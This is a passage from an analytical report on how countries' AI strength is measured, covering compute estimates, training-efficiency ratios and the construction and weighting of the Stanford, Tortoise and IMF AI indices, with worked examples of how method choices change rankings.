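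### Machines, buildings, megawatts and chips

The Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is the oldest source. Owners have to submit their machines, which few AI companies do and Chinese centres have largely stopped doing. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a precision that physicists need but AI developers mostly don't, so a country can do well on it with little AI hardware. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, all strong in traditional supercomputing, had marginal shares. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems.

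Data centres are easier to count than computing power is to measure, but the count is a worse basis for comparing countries. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 523 in the United Kingdom, 449 in China and 153 in India, and warns that these counts ignore size, computing capacity and use. Britain ranks above China on this list, though few people would conclude that it has more computing power. The counts themselves are also uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 facilities in China, over twice Stanford's number.

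Everlyn and colleagues prefer to measure data centres by their electrical capacity. They expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts. They note that other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Electrical capacity is a better guide to size than a count of buildings, but these totals include data centres that mostly store files or stream video, and newer chips do far more calculations per watt than older ones.

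Estimates based on chips come closest to what AI developers care about. They usually count **H100-equivalents**, named after the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023 and 2024. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips count as about 760 H100s, and a thousand of Nvidia's B200s as about 2,500.

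The unit does not account for memory or software. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at many tasks. This omission probably makes Chinese chips look more capable than they are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

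Official Chinese figures use a different unit, the exaFLOPS. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the government aimed for 300 exaFLOPS of national computing capacity in 2025, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second but almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. The target therefore equals about 4.5 million H100s, but mistaking the operations for 8-bit ones would reduce that figure to only 150,000.

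Epoch AI's newest estimate is based on customs records of chip shipments, plus the chips that China makes itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) explains that customs records can be used this way because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. The same article puts the American share for the first half of 2026 at 78% and reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of compute is smaller because its chips are slower on average. The world's stock has grown so fast that chips from before 2022 add little to the total, so these shares are a fair approximation of installed compute.

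The table combines each measure with the revised counts of 59 American and 35 Chinese notable models for 2025.

| Measure of compute | United States | China | US relative to China | China's lead in models per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 | 7.2 |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| AI cluster performance, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 | 3.0 |
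| Data-centre power, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The second row is the most defensible, though it sets the models of 2025 against some chips that arrived too late to train them.

Counting planned sites can distort a ranking more than any choice of unit. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and gives China 400,000. The whole world had only about 17 million at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Voronoi's numbers closely match TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a vendor's ranking based on Epoch AI's cluster data. Those data include a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, very roughly estimated at 20 million H100-equivalents, and a separate entry of 2.5 million for part of the same campus. South Korea's 5.1 million in both rankings is exactly the estimate for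 one planned site. Epoch AI labels all of these as planned, so whoever counted them together with working machines made the error.

### Whose compute is it?

A data centre in Malaysia can belong to an American company and serve a Chinese customer. Which country gets credit for its computing power depends on whether the ranking goes by location, ownership or use.

Counting by location and counting by ownership can give very different results for the same country. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions, from raw materials to finished services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor local operations prove that a government has control.

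Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This figure includes the companies' chips abroad and excludes all other American owners, so it isn't comparable to the 72% for chips in the United States. Ownership is also a poor guide to who trains models, because most frontier developers rent their chips (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Epoch has since begun to estimate chip use as well, for five leading American developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

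Chinese companies rent a lot of computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China's total was then about 2 million, and the rented chips could increase that by up to half. An increase of half would reduce China's lead in models per unit of compute from 4.3-fold to about 2.8-fold.

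Rented chips should count toward the denominator in a measure of how efficiently Chinese laboratories work, but not in a measure of what China could keep running in a conflict, since a foreign government can order the provider to cut off access.

Smuggled chips are harder to assign to a country, because customs records are least reliable where traders have a reason to falsify them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

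Another weakness of dividing by national totals is that they include computing power that frontier labs don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that much of the world's capacity serves other customers and purposes. A chip that picks advertisements for a social network lowers its country's ratio of models to compute, even though it has no bearing on the country's AI laboratories. Dividing by training compute avoids this problem but leaves little to compare outside the United States and China, which Poleg finds account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

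### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. The Chinese data centre, Horinger, is a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The other, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models.

Huawei does not publish the campus's capacity, so Epoch AI estimated it from satellite images. Its researchers identified the cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Spinning fans and a plume of vapour showed that some buildings were running, and by November the researchers judged that three were running. They inferred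 from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so Horinger could have from 3% to 12% of the American site's capacity even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact.

The Horinger site also shows why power is a poor stand-in for compute. The 81,000 H100-equivalents there use 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By Stanford's figures, the world average at the end of 2025 was about 580. The gap would be wider on a like-for-like basis, because Stanford's figures include power for cooling and Horinger's do not. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a building due in early 2028 will raise the campus's power by more than 60% but its compute by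 only 36%.

Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger, which has about 4% of the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. The ratio between the countries' largest sites is 14 to 1, twice the ratio between their national totals. A developer planning a very large training run would care more about the ratio between sites, because such a run needs many chips that can exchange data quickly.

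### ISTIC's efficiency ratio

The clearest claim about output per unit of training compute comes from ISTIC, the institute behind China's Global AI Innovation Index, which reported in July 2026 that Chinese models had a 30.4% advantage over American ones. Liu's article doesn't identify the models or the "intelligence index" that ISTIC divided by training compute. ISTIC may have used the Intelligence Index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but the shared name is the only evidence. Dividing any ordinary benchmark score by training compute would give a misleading ratio, whichever countries were compared.

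Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time compute grows tenfold, at least until they get near the top of the scale. In symbols,

S = a + b log₁₀ C

where S is the score, C the training compute, and a and b constants. Suppose b is 10 and every laboratory in the world is equally skilled, so that all models lie on the same curve:

| Training compute (operations) | Score | Score per 10²⁴ operations |
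|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | 5 |
| 10²⁶ | 60 | 0.6 |

The model with 10²⁵ operations looks more than eight times as efficient as the one with 10²⁶, and the smallest model looks 67 times as efficient. A laboratory could improve its ratio by ending its training runs early. Because American developers have more chips and train larger models, they would score lower than their Chinese rivals on this ratio even if they were somewhat more skilled.

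Averaging across a country's models makes the problem worse. A country with the two larger models in the table averages 2.8, while a country with all three averages 15.2. The second country appears more than five times as efficient because it also released a small model.

The 30.4% advantage is surprisingly small. If the Chinese models scored 90% as high as the American ones, a ratio of 1.304 would mean the Americans used only about 1.45 times as much compute. The real gap can be far larger. Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 caused about 120 times the carbon emissions of training DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from half a year earlier. Emissions also depend on the source of electricity, but that could hardly explain most of a 120-fold difference. ISTIC may have chosen models closer in size, or averaged them in some unusual way.

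It may also have divided by the logarithm of compute, which wouldn't help because the result would depend on the unit of compute, and an efficiency measure should not. The two larger models would get 50/25 = 2.0 and 60/26 = 2.3, a 15% advantage for the larger one. In units of 10¹⁵ operations, which researchers also use, the logarithms are 10 and 11 and the advantage shrinks to 9%.

### Fairer ways to compare training efficiency

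One solution is to fix the score and compare the compute needed to reach it. If a laboratory scores 50 with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and the curve above gives 10²⁵ for that score, the laboratory is 3.3 times as efficient at that level. The benchmark's arbitrary zero doesn't affect this figure, because it is a ratio of two amounts of compute.

The comparison only works between models that reach the same level, so it cannot be used at the frontier if only one country has got that far. It must also allow for release dates, because developers learn from one another and the compute needed for a given score falls over time. If it halved every eight months, a model released eight months after its rival would need half as much compute even if its developers were no better. The usual delay between American models and their Chinese equivalents therefore makes the Chinese ones look more efficient than they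 are.

When no two models have the same score, analysts can fit the curve to many models from the same period and look at the residuals. The curve predicts 44.8 for a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If it scores 50, its residual is +5.2 points. The residual translates back into compute through

efficiency relative to the curve = 10^(residual / b)

which is 10^0.52, or 3.3 again. The two methods agree here because the curve is straight. They can differ if it flattens near the top of a benchmark, where a large saving in compute hardly shows up in the score.

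Residuals require compute figures that do not come from the scores themselves. However, when a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark performance, as a footnote in Stanford HAI's report explains. A model with compute inferred this way has a residual near zero because its compute was estimated from its scores. An analyst who includes many such American models would therefore find that American developers perform about as well as their compute predicts.

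Someone who only wants to use a model may care more about its running cost:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Prices per token (a small chunk of text) are a poor substitute for measurements of compute. ISTIC says leading Chinese models charge about a quarter of the American price per token. But a model that costs a quarter as much per token, uses three times as many tokens and succeeds half as often would cost 1.5 times as much per completed task. Prices also include profits or subsidies, so they are not evidence of how much compute a model uses. Stanford HAI cites estimates by Jegham and colleagues that DeepSeek V3.2 uses about 23 watt-hours to answer a medium-length prompt, slightly more than GPT-5 at its high setting and about four times as much as Claude 4 Opus.

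### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

The best-documented case is old. DeepSeek and the American company Meta both published enough about DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, for outsiders to calculate their training compute. The usual approximation is six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

- DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
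- Llama 3.1 uses 405 billion and trained on about 15.6 trillion, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵.

DeepSeek reported better results than Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. General progress in the five months between the two releases can explain only a small part of that difference. A larger part comes from DeepSeek's design, which uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token. Any developer can copy this design, though Meta chose not to use it for Llama 3.1.

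This is strong evidence of DeepSeek's skill, but one pair of models can't establish a national difference. Llama was not the most efficient American model, and American developers can also get good results from small models. Stanford HAI highlights Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and achieves what the report calls comparable results on several benchmarks. "Comparable" is generous, since the accompanying chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% on a mathematics test where Grok 4 scores 92.7%. Still, comparing Olmo with a large Chinese model could make the United States look like the more efficient country.

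Nobody can repeat the Llama calculation for the leading American models of 2025 and 2026 because their developers no longer disclose training compute. Stanford HAI concludes that recent comparisons between the two countries "cannot be fully substantiated". Chinese figures raise doubts too. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China asks what DeepSeek could do with its reported chips, and whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as it says it did. Published figures also usually cover only the final training run. A laboratory that needs ten failed experiments before a small final run may use more compute overall than one that needs two before a large final run.

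### Borrowed compute and scarce chips

Distillation complicates the accounting further. Suppose a student model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 57 instead of the expected 50 because it learned from the outputs of a teacher model trained with 10²⁶. This 7-point residual makes its developer look five times as efficient as average. If the teacher's compute were counted in full, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and the student would look inefficient.

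The right figure depends on the purpose. The low figure correctly measures the computing power needed to make the student, because the teacher already existed and its training required nothing extra from the student's developer. But the low figure is far too optimistic for predicting how that developer would do without a teacher. American companies also distil their own large models into small ones, so the correction would have to apply to both countries.

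Export controls officially keep the best American chips out of China, which gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to save compute. Some of the resulting efficiency reflects skill, but scarcity also pushes developers towards smaller models, which automatically have a higher ratio of score to compute.

China cannot quickly replace the missing chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap may widen by 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, a component that AI chips depend on, and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 99 to 1.

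A change in American policy could alter China's position much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also exceed China's entire stock at the end of 2025, so its models per unit of installed compute would at first drop by more than half, although its developers would be better off.

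*AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the American government and AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, chips rented outside China and distillation at the same time. If the restrictions hold, the next Chinese models will be better evidence of efficiency than the current ones, because more of the compute behind them will be China's own.

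## How composite indices combine totals and rates

A composite index combines dozens of indicators, some totals and some rates, so it is rarely obvious how much a country's size affects its score. Stanford's ranking by "absolute" values and Tortoise's index each give about a quarter of their weight to measures that don't grow with population, while the IMF's index consists largely of rates. This difference helps explain why India ranks so differently on the Stanford and IMF lists.

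### From raw data to a score

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool calculates a country's score in three steps, which Fattorini and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper. The first is min-max rescaling, which puts every indicator on a range from 0 to 100:

x = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

American AI companies received $67.2 billion of private investment in 2023, the most of any country in the tool, and Chinese companies received $7.8 billion. If the lowest country received almost nothing, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China scores about 12.

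The 42 indicators belong to eight groups, called pillars. The second step averages the indicators within each pillar, and the third averages the pillars:

pillar score p = Σ(w × x) / Σw

index score V = Σ(W × p) / ΣW

Here w is the weight of an indicator and W the weight of a pillar, both between 0 and 10. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the medians. Research and development gets 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, policy and governance 4, and diversity 1. Education, public opinion and responsible AI get 2 each. The team also lowered some weights because the data were limited, so a low weight can mean that an indicator is either unimportant or badly measured. Three indicators have a weight of zero.

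An indicator's share of the whole index is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Private investment has 10 of the 63 points in the economy pillar, which has 8 of the 35 points for all pillars, so its share is 3.6%. It therefore adds 3.6 points to the American score and 0.4 to the Chinese one. The same calculation gives these shares for the 2023 ranking:

| Indicator | Pillar | Share of the index |
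|---|---|---|
| Performance of supercomputers | Infrastructure | 6.3% |
| Number of supercomputers | Infrastructure | 5.7% |
| Median internet speed | Infrastructure | 5.1% |
| Existence of a national AI strategy | Policy and governance | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | Policy and governance | 4.4% |
| Notable AI models | Research and development | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | Economy | 3.6% |
| AI patents granted | Research and development | 3.3% |
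| AI talent concentration | Economy | 2.2% |

Internet speed has more weight in the index than notable models, which the four experts probably did not intend. This happens because the research pillar divides its weight among eleven indicators, while infrastructure had only three in 2023. A fourth infrastructure indicator, semiconductor exports, had no data for that year, so its weight went to the other three. The two supercomputer indicators make up 12% of the index, and both come from the Top500, which is a poor guide to AI hardware.

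A country gets 4.4 points if it has a national strategy and 0 if it doesn't. Only nine points separated third place from tenth in 2023. A country in tenth place that had no strategy could have climbed to about sixth by publishing one.

### Filling the gaps

When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of the countries that do. In 2023 the team had data on 98% of the indicators for the United States, 83% for China and 55% for Russia, so almost half of the values behind Russia's score were medians of other countries' figures.

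The median is a poor guess when "no data" means "none". Only 42% of the countries had figures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. These figures come from a catalogue of known models, so most of the remaining countries probably had none listed. The tool would still give each of them the median of the countries with listed models.

Filling a missing value with the median also affects totals and rates very differently. For example, Zeki's count of top AI authors and inventors, which the 2023 tool didn't use, has no figure for China. Among the seven other countries followed here, the median total is Switzerland's 9,980, which would be far too low for China. The median rate is Britain's 49.6 per 100,000 people, which would give China about 700,000 authors and inventors. After rescaling, China would score 3 out of 100 with the median total and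 43 with the median rate.

Fattorini and colleagues do not specify whether the tool fills gaps before or after it divides by population. Filling them first would greatly inflate the per capita figures of small countries with missing data. Luxembourg, for example, had data for only 81% of the indicators in 2023. Suppose the median country has four foundation models and the tool credits Luxembourg with four. That is about six per million inhabitants, and the United States would need around 2,000 models to match it.

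### What the per-capita switch changes

The United States led the 2023 ranking by totals with 70.06 points, ahead of China with 40.17, the United Kingdom with 27.21 and India with 25.54. The United Arab Emirates came fifth with 22.72, South Korea seventh with 20.48 and Singapore tenth with 18.15. When the ranking is switched to per capita, Luxembourg led with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Fattorini and colleagues also name the United Kingdom and Switzerland among the countries that score especially well per capita.

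The ranking in totals also includes nine indicators that are rates, averages, yes-or-no questions or scores, such as internet speed, the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills and the balance of men and women among them. Together these nine had about 25% of the weight in 2023. They are a large part of why Luxembourg came third in the tool's separate index of economic competitiveness, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09, even though that index also uses the absolute values. The Emirates also came fifth partly because of fast internet, a fairly even gender balance and a net inflow of AI talent.

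These nine should stay unchanged when a user switches to per-capita values. If India and Singapore both had 1% of their LinkedIn members in AI, dividing those shares by population would make Singapore's figure 240 times India's. Dividing a national strategy by population would make even less sense, since a country needs only one, whatever its size. The 2024 paper does not list the indicators that the switch divides, so readers can't check that it leaves these nine unchanged.

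Some true totals are also poorly suited to being divided by population. A parliament can regulate AI with one law whether it governs a million people or a billion. The United States has about 500 times as many people as Luxembourg, so it would need about 500 AI laws to match one in Luxembourg per person. It had passed 23 since 2017. It would likewise need about 500 supercomputers to match one in Luxembourg, as many as the entire Top500 list contains. Fattorini and colleagues single out three pillars to explain Luxembourg's first place, and two of them are policy and infrastructure.

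A very small country can also set the scale for everyone else. In the invented example, Norland has 20 AI papers per 100,000 people and Quill has 60. Suppose that Tarn has the lowest rate, 10, and that a second indicator with equal weight gives Norland 60 points and Quill 40. Then a city-state called Carrow joins the index, with 200,000 inhabitants and 820 papers, or 410 per 100,000. Carrow doesn't affect the scale of the second indicator.

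| | Papers, rescaled without Carrow | Papers, rescaled with Carrow | Second indicator | Index without Carrow | Index with Carrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 20 | 2.5 | 60 | 40 | 31 |
| Quill | 100 | 12.5 | 40 | 70 | 26 |

Quill falls behind Norland although nothing has changed in either country. Carrow's rate reduces their 80-point difference in papers to 10 points, so their order now depends on the second indicator. That rate might be due to chance, as rates in tiny populations often are.

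Very small countries also seem to set the top of many scales in the actual per-capita scores. Luxembourg and Singapore are within about three points of each other, and the next country is 16 points further down.

Index makers can limit the effect of extreme values by capping them or by rescaling the logarithms of the rates, but Stanford's formula does neither. With logarithms, Quill would stay ahead of Norland, 44 points to 39, even with Carrow in the index.

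### How a small share of rates can change the order

Rates make up about 25% of Tortoise's index and totals the rest. Even at that share, rates have a large effect on every country except the United States. The next table combines totals and rates for Zeki's authors and inventors in Tortoise's proportions, after rescaling each separately.

| Country | Totals, rescaled | Rates, rescaled | 75% totals, 25% rates |
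|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 57 | 89 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 100 | 27 |
| Singapore | 2 | 99 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 43 | 22 |
| India | 22 | 0 | 16 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 23 | 6 |
| South Korea | 1 | 7 | 3 |

India ranks second on totals but fifth on the combined index. The United States is so far ahead on totals that all the other countries score in the bottom quarter of the scale, where totals separate them by only a few points. Their rates are spread over the whole scale, so rates largely determine their order. The same effect probably helps Singapore rank third in Tortoise's actual index, a position that Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* attributes partly to the country's intensity.

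The IMF's index goes further towards rates, and its order is different again:

| Country | Stanford rank, 2024 data | Tortoise rank, 2025 | IMF score, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0.771 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 0.635 |
| India | 3 | below 6 | 0.493 |
| South Korea | 4 | 5 | 0.727 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 0.731 |
| Singapore | below 5 | 3 | 0.801 |
| Switzerland | below 5 | 12 | 0.757 |
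| United Arab Emirates | below 5 | below 6 | 0.628 |

China ranks second on both lists that rely more on totals, but sixth of these eight countries on the IMF's list. The United States does well on all three, so its position doesn't depend on the mix of totals and rates.

In ISTIC's 2026 index, which also mixes totals and rates, China is slightly closer to the United States than to third place. It is about 18 points behind the United States and, according to Liu, 20.5 points ahead of the third country. In Stanford's latest scores, for 2024, China is much closer to third place. Outlook Business reported scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India.

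The two indices also show different trends. In ISTIC's index, the gap between the leaders narrowed from 22.0 points for 2023 to 20.0 for 2024 and 18.0 for 2025. In Stanford's, it widened from 29.9 points for 2023 in one edition to 41.7 for 2024 in the next. Stanford changed its indicators between those editions, so the increase is weak evidence that China fell further behind.

Different ways of rescaling may explain part of the disagreement. Liu reports that Britain's score for AI venture investment rose by almost 35 points in a year. By Stanford's figures, Britain's private AI investment in 2025 was about 2% of America's, so min-max rescaling of those totals would give Britain a total of about 2 points. ISTIC must be using very different data, dividing the totals by something, or compressing the top of the scale. Compression would also help China, because a very large American lead would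 produce a smaller gap in points.

### How a new edition changes an old year

For the November 2025 edition of Stanford's tool, Fattorini and colleagues switched to "a streamlined indicator set" and recalculated earlier years. Eastern Eye's *India ranks third in Stanford's global AI rankings* and Outlook Business both report that India climbed from seventh in 2023 and Britain rose from sixth. The previous edition had ranked India fourth and Britain third for 2023.

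| | Rank for 2023, 2024 edition | Rank for 2023, 2025 edition | Rank for 2024, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The revision moved each country by three places, although the events of 2023 had not changed. Britain fell from third to sixth, a larger move than its one-place rise to fifth after a year of real developments. A British minister could truthfully cite the rise from sixth, and the opposition could just as truthfully cite the fall from third, because they would be using different versions of the earlier ranking.

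The comparison within one edition is better because it applies the same method to both years. By that measure, India climbed four places. But the size of the climb depends on the choice of indicators, and between the two editions' headline rankings, India moved only from fourth to third.

It isn't clear which changes lowered India's rank for 2023 the most. Eastern Eye counts seven pillars in the new edition, one fewer than before, while Outlook Business still describes 42 indicators in eight areas, probably from the older documentation. Late additions to the underlying databases may also have affected the rank, as they did counts of notable models. Stanford HAI has said it will update the tool again by the end of 2026, which could also change India's third place for 2024.

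Scores from different editions are even less comparable than ranks. India's score fell from 25.54 in the 2024 edition to 21.59 in the 2025 edition even though its rank improved, and Britain's fell from 27.21 to 16.64. With fewer indicators, each remaining one counts for more, and a country that did well on a deleted indicator loses those points whatever it does.

### The Davos dispute

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected to the IMF placing India in a second group of AI countries. He cited Stanford's ranking, which placed India third.

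Both verdicts follow from the same facts about India. In the example with Zeki's authors and inventors, India came second in totals, with 22 points, and last in rates, with 0. Stanford's tool contains many totals that favour India. Its rankings for 2023, for example, put India first in citations of AI conference papers and second in AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The IMF's index mostly describes conditions for a typical person or firm. A software engineer in Bengaluru may have everything she needs to work with AI, but the index also reflects the hundreds of millions of Indians who live in poorer and less connected places. It is more useful than Stanford's for judging how widely India's economy could adopt AI in the next few years, while Stanford's is more useful to a company looking for a large pool of AI engineers.

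Vaishnaw's reply has another weakness, because ranking third doesn't put a country in the first group. On Stanford's 2024 scores, India is 15 points behind China and 57 behind the United States, but only five ahead of Britain. Dividing the list at its widest gaps would put India with Britain and South Korea. Fattorini and colleagues describe three tiers for 2017 to 2023, with the United States and China at the top and Britain and India in the middle. ISTIC also has two countries in its first tier. On this point, Stanford's totals support the IMF's grouping better than they support Vaishnaw's objection.

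India could have made a stronger case with the World Bank's comparison. India's IMF score is slightly higher than the complexity of its economy would predict, which suggests that it is doing reasonably well for its stage of development.

### Changing the weights

If a ranking holds only for one set of weights, it mostly reflects the opinions of whoever chose them. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, tested this on the 2023 edition of Tortoise's index. That edition scored 62 countries on seven dimensions, with the following weights:

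- research 26%
- commercial ventures 24%
- talent 15%
- development 14%
- infrastructure 11%
- operating environment 6%
- government strategy 4%

Their first concern was double counting. Countries that do well in research also tend to do well in commercial ventures and development, with correlations of about 0.85 in both cases. A weighted sum rewards such a country several times for what may be one underlying strength. The researchers therefore replaced the sum with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that allows for overlap. When all the overlaps are between pairs of dimensions, as here, it comes down to

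score = weighted sum + ½ Σ (overlap × difference between the two dimensions)

Suppose two dimensions each have a weight of one half and an overlap of 0.2. A country with 80 in both gets 80. A country with 100 and 60 has the same weighted sum but gets an extra 0.1 × 40, for a total of 84. A second high score in an overlapping dimension therefore adds less than the first.

Campello and colleagues estimated the overlaps from the correlations in two ways. The milder version, which they consider fairer, swapped Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany, and left the rest of the top ten unchanged. The stronger version also put South Korea ahead of Britain and brought India into tenth place.

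They then repeatedly replaced Tortoise's weights with randomly drawn ones, recording how often each country finished in each position. To turn these results into one ranking, they compared the countries in pairs. Germany, for example, ranks above Canada if it finishes ahead of Canada in more than half of the draws. In a separate run, they kept only the draws in which the dimensions had the same order of importance as in Tortoise's index, with research first and government strategy last.

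| Country | Tortoise, 2023 | Mild correction for overlap | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | 8 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 9 | below 10 | 6 |

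The first two places are secure, and the third is nearly so, but South Korea could rank anywhere from fourth to ninth. It swaps places with Canada if the weight of infrastructure rises from 11% to 12% and that of the operating environment falls from 6% to 5%.

Across all 62 countries, random weights reversed the order of about 30% of pairs in Tortoise's ranking. When the weights kept Tortoise's order of importance, the figure was still 26%. Most of these reversals must be further down the list than the top-ten table shows.

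Completely random weights are not neutral, because on average they give each dimension a seventh of the total. Government strategy then counts for 14% instead of 4%, and research falls to the same level. Few people would choose those weights deliberately. Britain's drop to seventh shows that its rank depends on the dimensions Tortoise considers most important, which is a problem only for those who disagree with Tortoise. Britain stays fourth in the run that keeps the order of importance, which is the fairer test.

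Campello and colleagues conclude that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because theirs are closer to the rankings from the individual draws. But they built their rankings from those draws, so this closeness is almost guaranteed.

Their study also takes the scores for the seven dimensions as given, so it tests the effect of changing the weights but not the mix of totals and rates inside each dimension. Singapore stays third under nearly every change of weights in the study, but it was tenth in Stanford's totals for the same year. In the example with Zeki's authors and inventors, Singapore is ahead of India when rates make up 25% of the score, but it would fall behind if rates made up less than about 17%.

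## Choosing metrics to test claims about AI competition

Most claims that a country is "ahead" in AI fall into four kinds, and a measure that suits one kind can be badly wrong for another.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Common misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The country has the best model | Capability of its best model, undivided | Quoting the gap between two test scores as a percentage |
| It can build the next frontier model | Total compute, money and specialists | Citing models or researchers per person |
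| It will gain the most economically | Share of people and firms that use AI | Citing the number of models or patents it produces |
| It uses its inputs best | Output per dollar or per unit of compute | Leaving out part of the inputs, as in the 23-to-1 spending claim, or dividing a score that has no real zero, as ISTIC may have done |

The first claim needs no denominator because one model can serve any number of people, given enough chips. Counting notable models isn't enough to test it, since a country with 30 good models may still lack the best one.

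Building a frontier model requires chips, money and specialists at the same time, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a project needs 10,000 chips and $1 billion, and two invented countries, Norland and Quill, want to run as many as they can. Norland has 50,000 chips and $10 billion, so its chips limit it to five projects. Quill has enough money for two but only 5,000 chips, so it can't run any, although it publishes three times as many papers per person as Norland.

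Adoption rates show how much a country might gain relative to the size of its economy. If AI raised output by 5% wherever people used it, then at Microsoft's latest adoption rates the United Arab Emirates would gain about 3.7% of GDP and the United States about 1.7%. In dollars, the American gain would be larger, at about $480 billion compared with about $20 billion for the Emirates. A claim about which country gains the most therefore has to specify whether the gain is measured as a share of GDP or in dollars.

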